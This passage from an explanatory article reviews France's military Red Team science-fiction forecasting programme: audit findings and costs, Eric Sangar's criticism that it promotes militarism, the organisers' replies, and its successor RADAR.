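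The ministry's forecasting specialists praised the programme warmly to Fayet and Férey, and one said it had opened the hierarchy's "chakras". It had drawn attention to neglected subjects such as the environment and cognitive warfare, the attempt to disrupt how people perceive and think. But by March 2023 the scenarios had not spread throughout the ministry. Some officials thought 2040 to 2060 was too distant and couldn't see how the present would lead there. The stories also named no adversaries, which made them harder to apply to real planning.

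France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, later reviewed the ministry's forecasting from 2017 to 2024. Theatrum Belli's *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées* summarises its findings. The auditors put the Red Team's cost at €5.83 million. They thought it useful for raising awareness of improbable events, but found its impact hard to measure and wanted the ministry to shift money towards research. The ministry's support for strategic research came to only about €2 million, apparently in 2024 alone.

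They also observed that, despite all its forecasting, the ministry had still been surprised by developments such as small armed drones and the high-intensity war in Ukraine. The Red Team's stories began in 2030, so it would be unfair to blame it for missing these. Still, the large war that broke out while the team was working was of a much more familiar kind than most of those it imagined.

The most impressive claim about the programme, and the least certain, comes from a former intelligence officer using the pseudonym Damien. In *Et si l’armée était le seul endroit où l’on est encore capable* (Lagane, Chauvancy and colleagues, 2026), he says he has heard that the programme identified about forty threats and influenced thinking about the design of France's next aircraft carrier. A change to the carrier could easily justify €5.83 million, but Damien doesn't say what changed.

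### Objections and replies

The main political criticism comes from the political scientist Eric Sangar, who argues that the Red Team promotes "exceptionalist militarism", in which armed forces justify a large expansion of their influence by presenting themselves as uniquely able to meet existential threats. In "Chronicle", civilian institutions are powerless and soldiers restore a shared reality. The ministry spread such stories widely through books and videos when relations between soldiers and politicians were already tense. The head of the armed forces had resigned in 2017 after a public dispute with President Macron over the budget, and in 2021 retired generals had signed an open letter warning of a collapse of civilisation.

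"Chronicle" supports only part of this. Its government does crumble, and soldiers do spend years interfering with what civilians perceive, but they act on the European Union's orders, outside France and in support of the previous authorities. Sangar also says they restore a unified nation-state, which isn't in PSL's synopsis. Several other scenarios show the army in trouble. In "After the Carbon Night" it may run out of energy before it can complete a rescue, and in "Facing the Hydra" it doesn't know how to fight its enemy. Writers whose job is to find an army's weak points will also tend to put soldiers at the centre of the story.

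The organisers' replies predate Sangar's work but are relevant to it. Chiva was open about wanting publicity. He told parliament that the programme's expertise was inseparable from making it known, and he hoped for films and comics that would reach young people. He also said that civilian ministries had approached his agency and that the method would suit education, research or the economy, so he was not claiming that only soldiers can face the future. His statements answer the charge about motive better than the one about effect. Nobody seems to have measured whether readers of the stories became more willing to give the armed forces a larger political role.

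A milder complaint is that the programme was mostly public relations. Fayet and Férey, citing an interview at the agency, call it a marketing tool as well as a forecasting one. Chiva had insisted that the project was "not a gimmick" and was meant to surprise and challenge the ministry. Both can be true, but the evidence needed to judge how much the programme achieved is largely secret.

Even complete openness might not show whether the scenarios worked. Michaud (2025), in *The French army's Red Team program*, calls the stories "dysperformative", meaning that they should provoke soldiers into preventing the events they describe. But if a disaster never happens, the scenario may have helped prevent it or may always have been far-fetched. To judge a scenario's effect, outsiders would have to know which projects the ministry started, changed or dropped because of it. Chiva promised an evaluation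 after the third season, but the ministry does not appear to have published one at that level of detail.

### After the third season

The team presented its last two scenarios at the Banque de France on 29 June 2023. By then Chiva had become head of the DGA, which launched the team's successor, RADAR, with a day of public workshops and talks in Paris on 7 November 2024. The Ministère des Armées' *Anticipation stratégique* (2024) presented RADAR as a way to continue and expand the Red Team's work.

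RADAR involves many more kinds of people. Writers and illustrators still contribute, alongside military experts and civilian decision-makers. The ministry also invited students, company heads, engineers and people from the arts to work through a crisis called "France Fiction 2034", identify present weaknesses and propose solutions. RADAR looks about ten years ahead, a much closer horizon than 2060. This fits Fayet and Férey's advice to look ten to fifteen years ahead, though the ministry may not have had it in mind. RADAR's *Menaces 2035* (2025), a short book published by Robert Laffont, covers new biological weapons, political polarisation and climate manipulation.

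The auditors put RADAR's cost at €2.61 million. In a set of interviews in July 2026, Damien described RADAR as an enlarged Red Team, while General Olivier Passot still listed the Red Team under the innovation agency and RADAR under the DGA. The ministry named no writers in its launch note for RADAR, so it is unclear whether Lucazeau has been involved.
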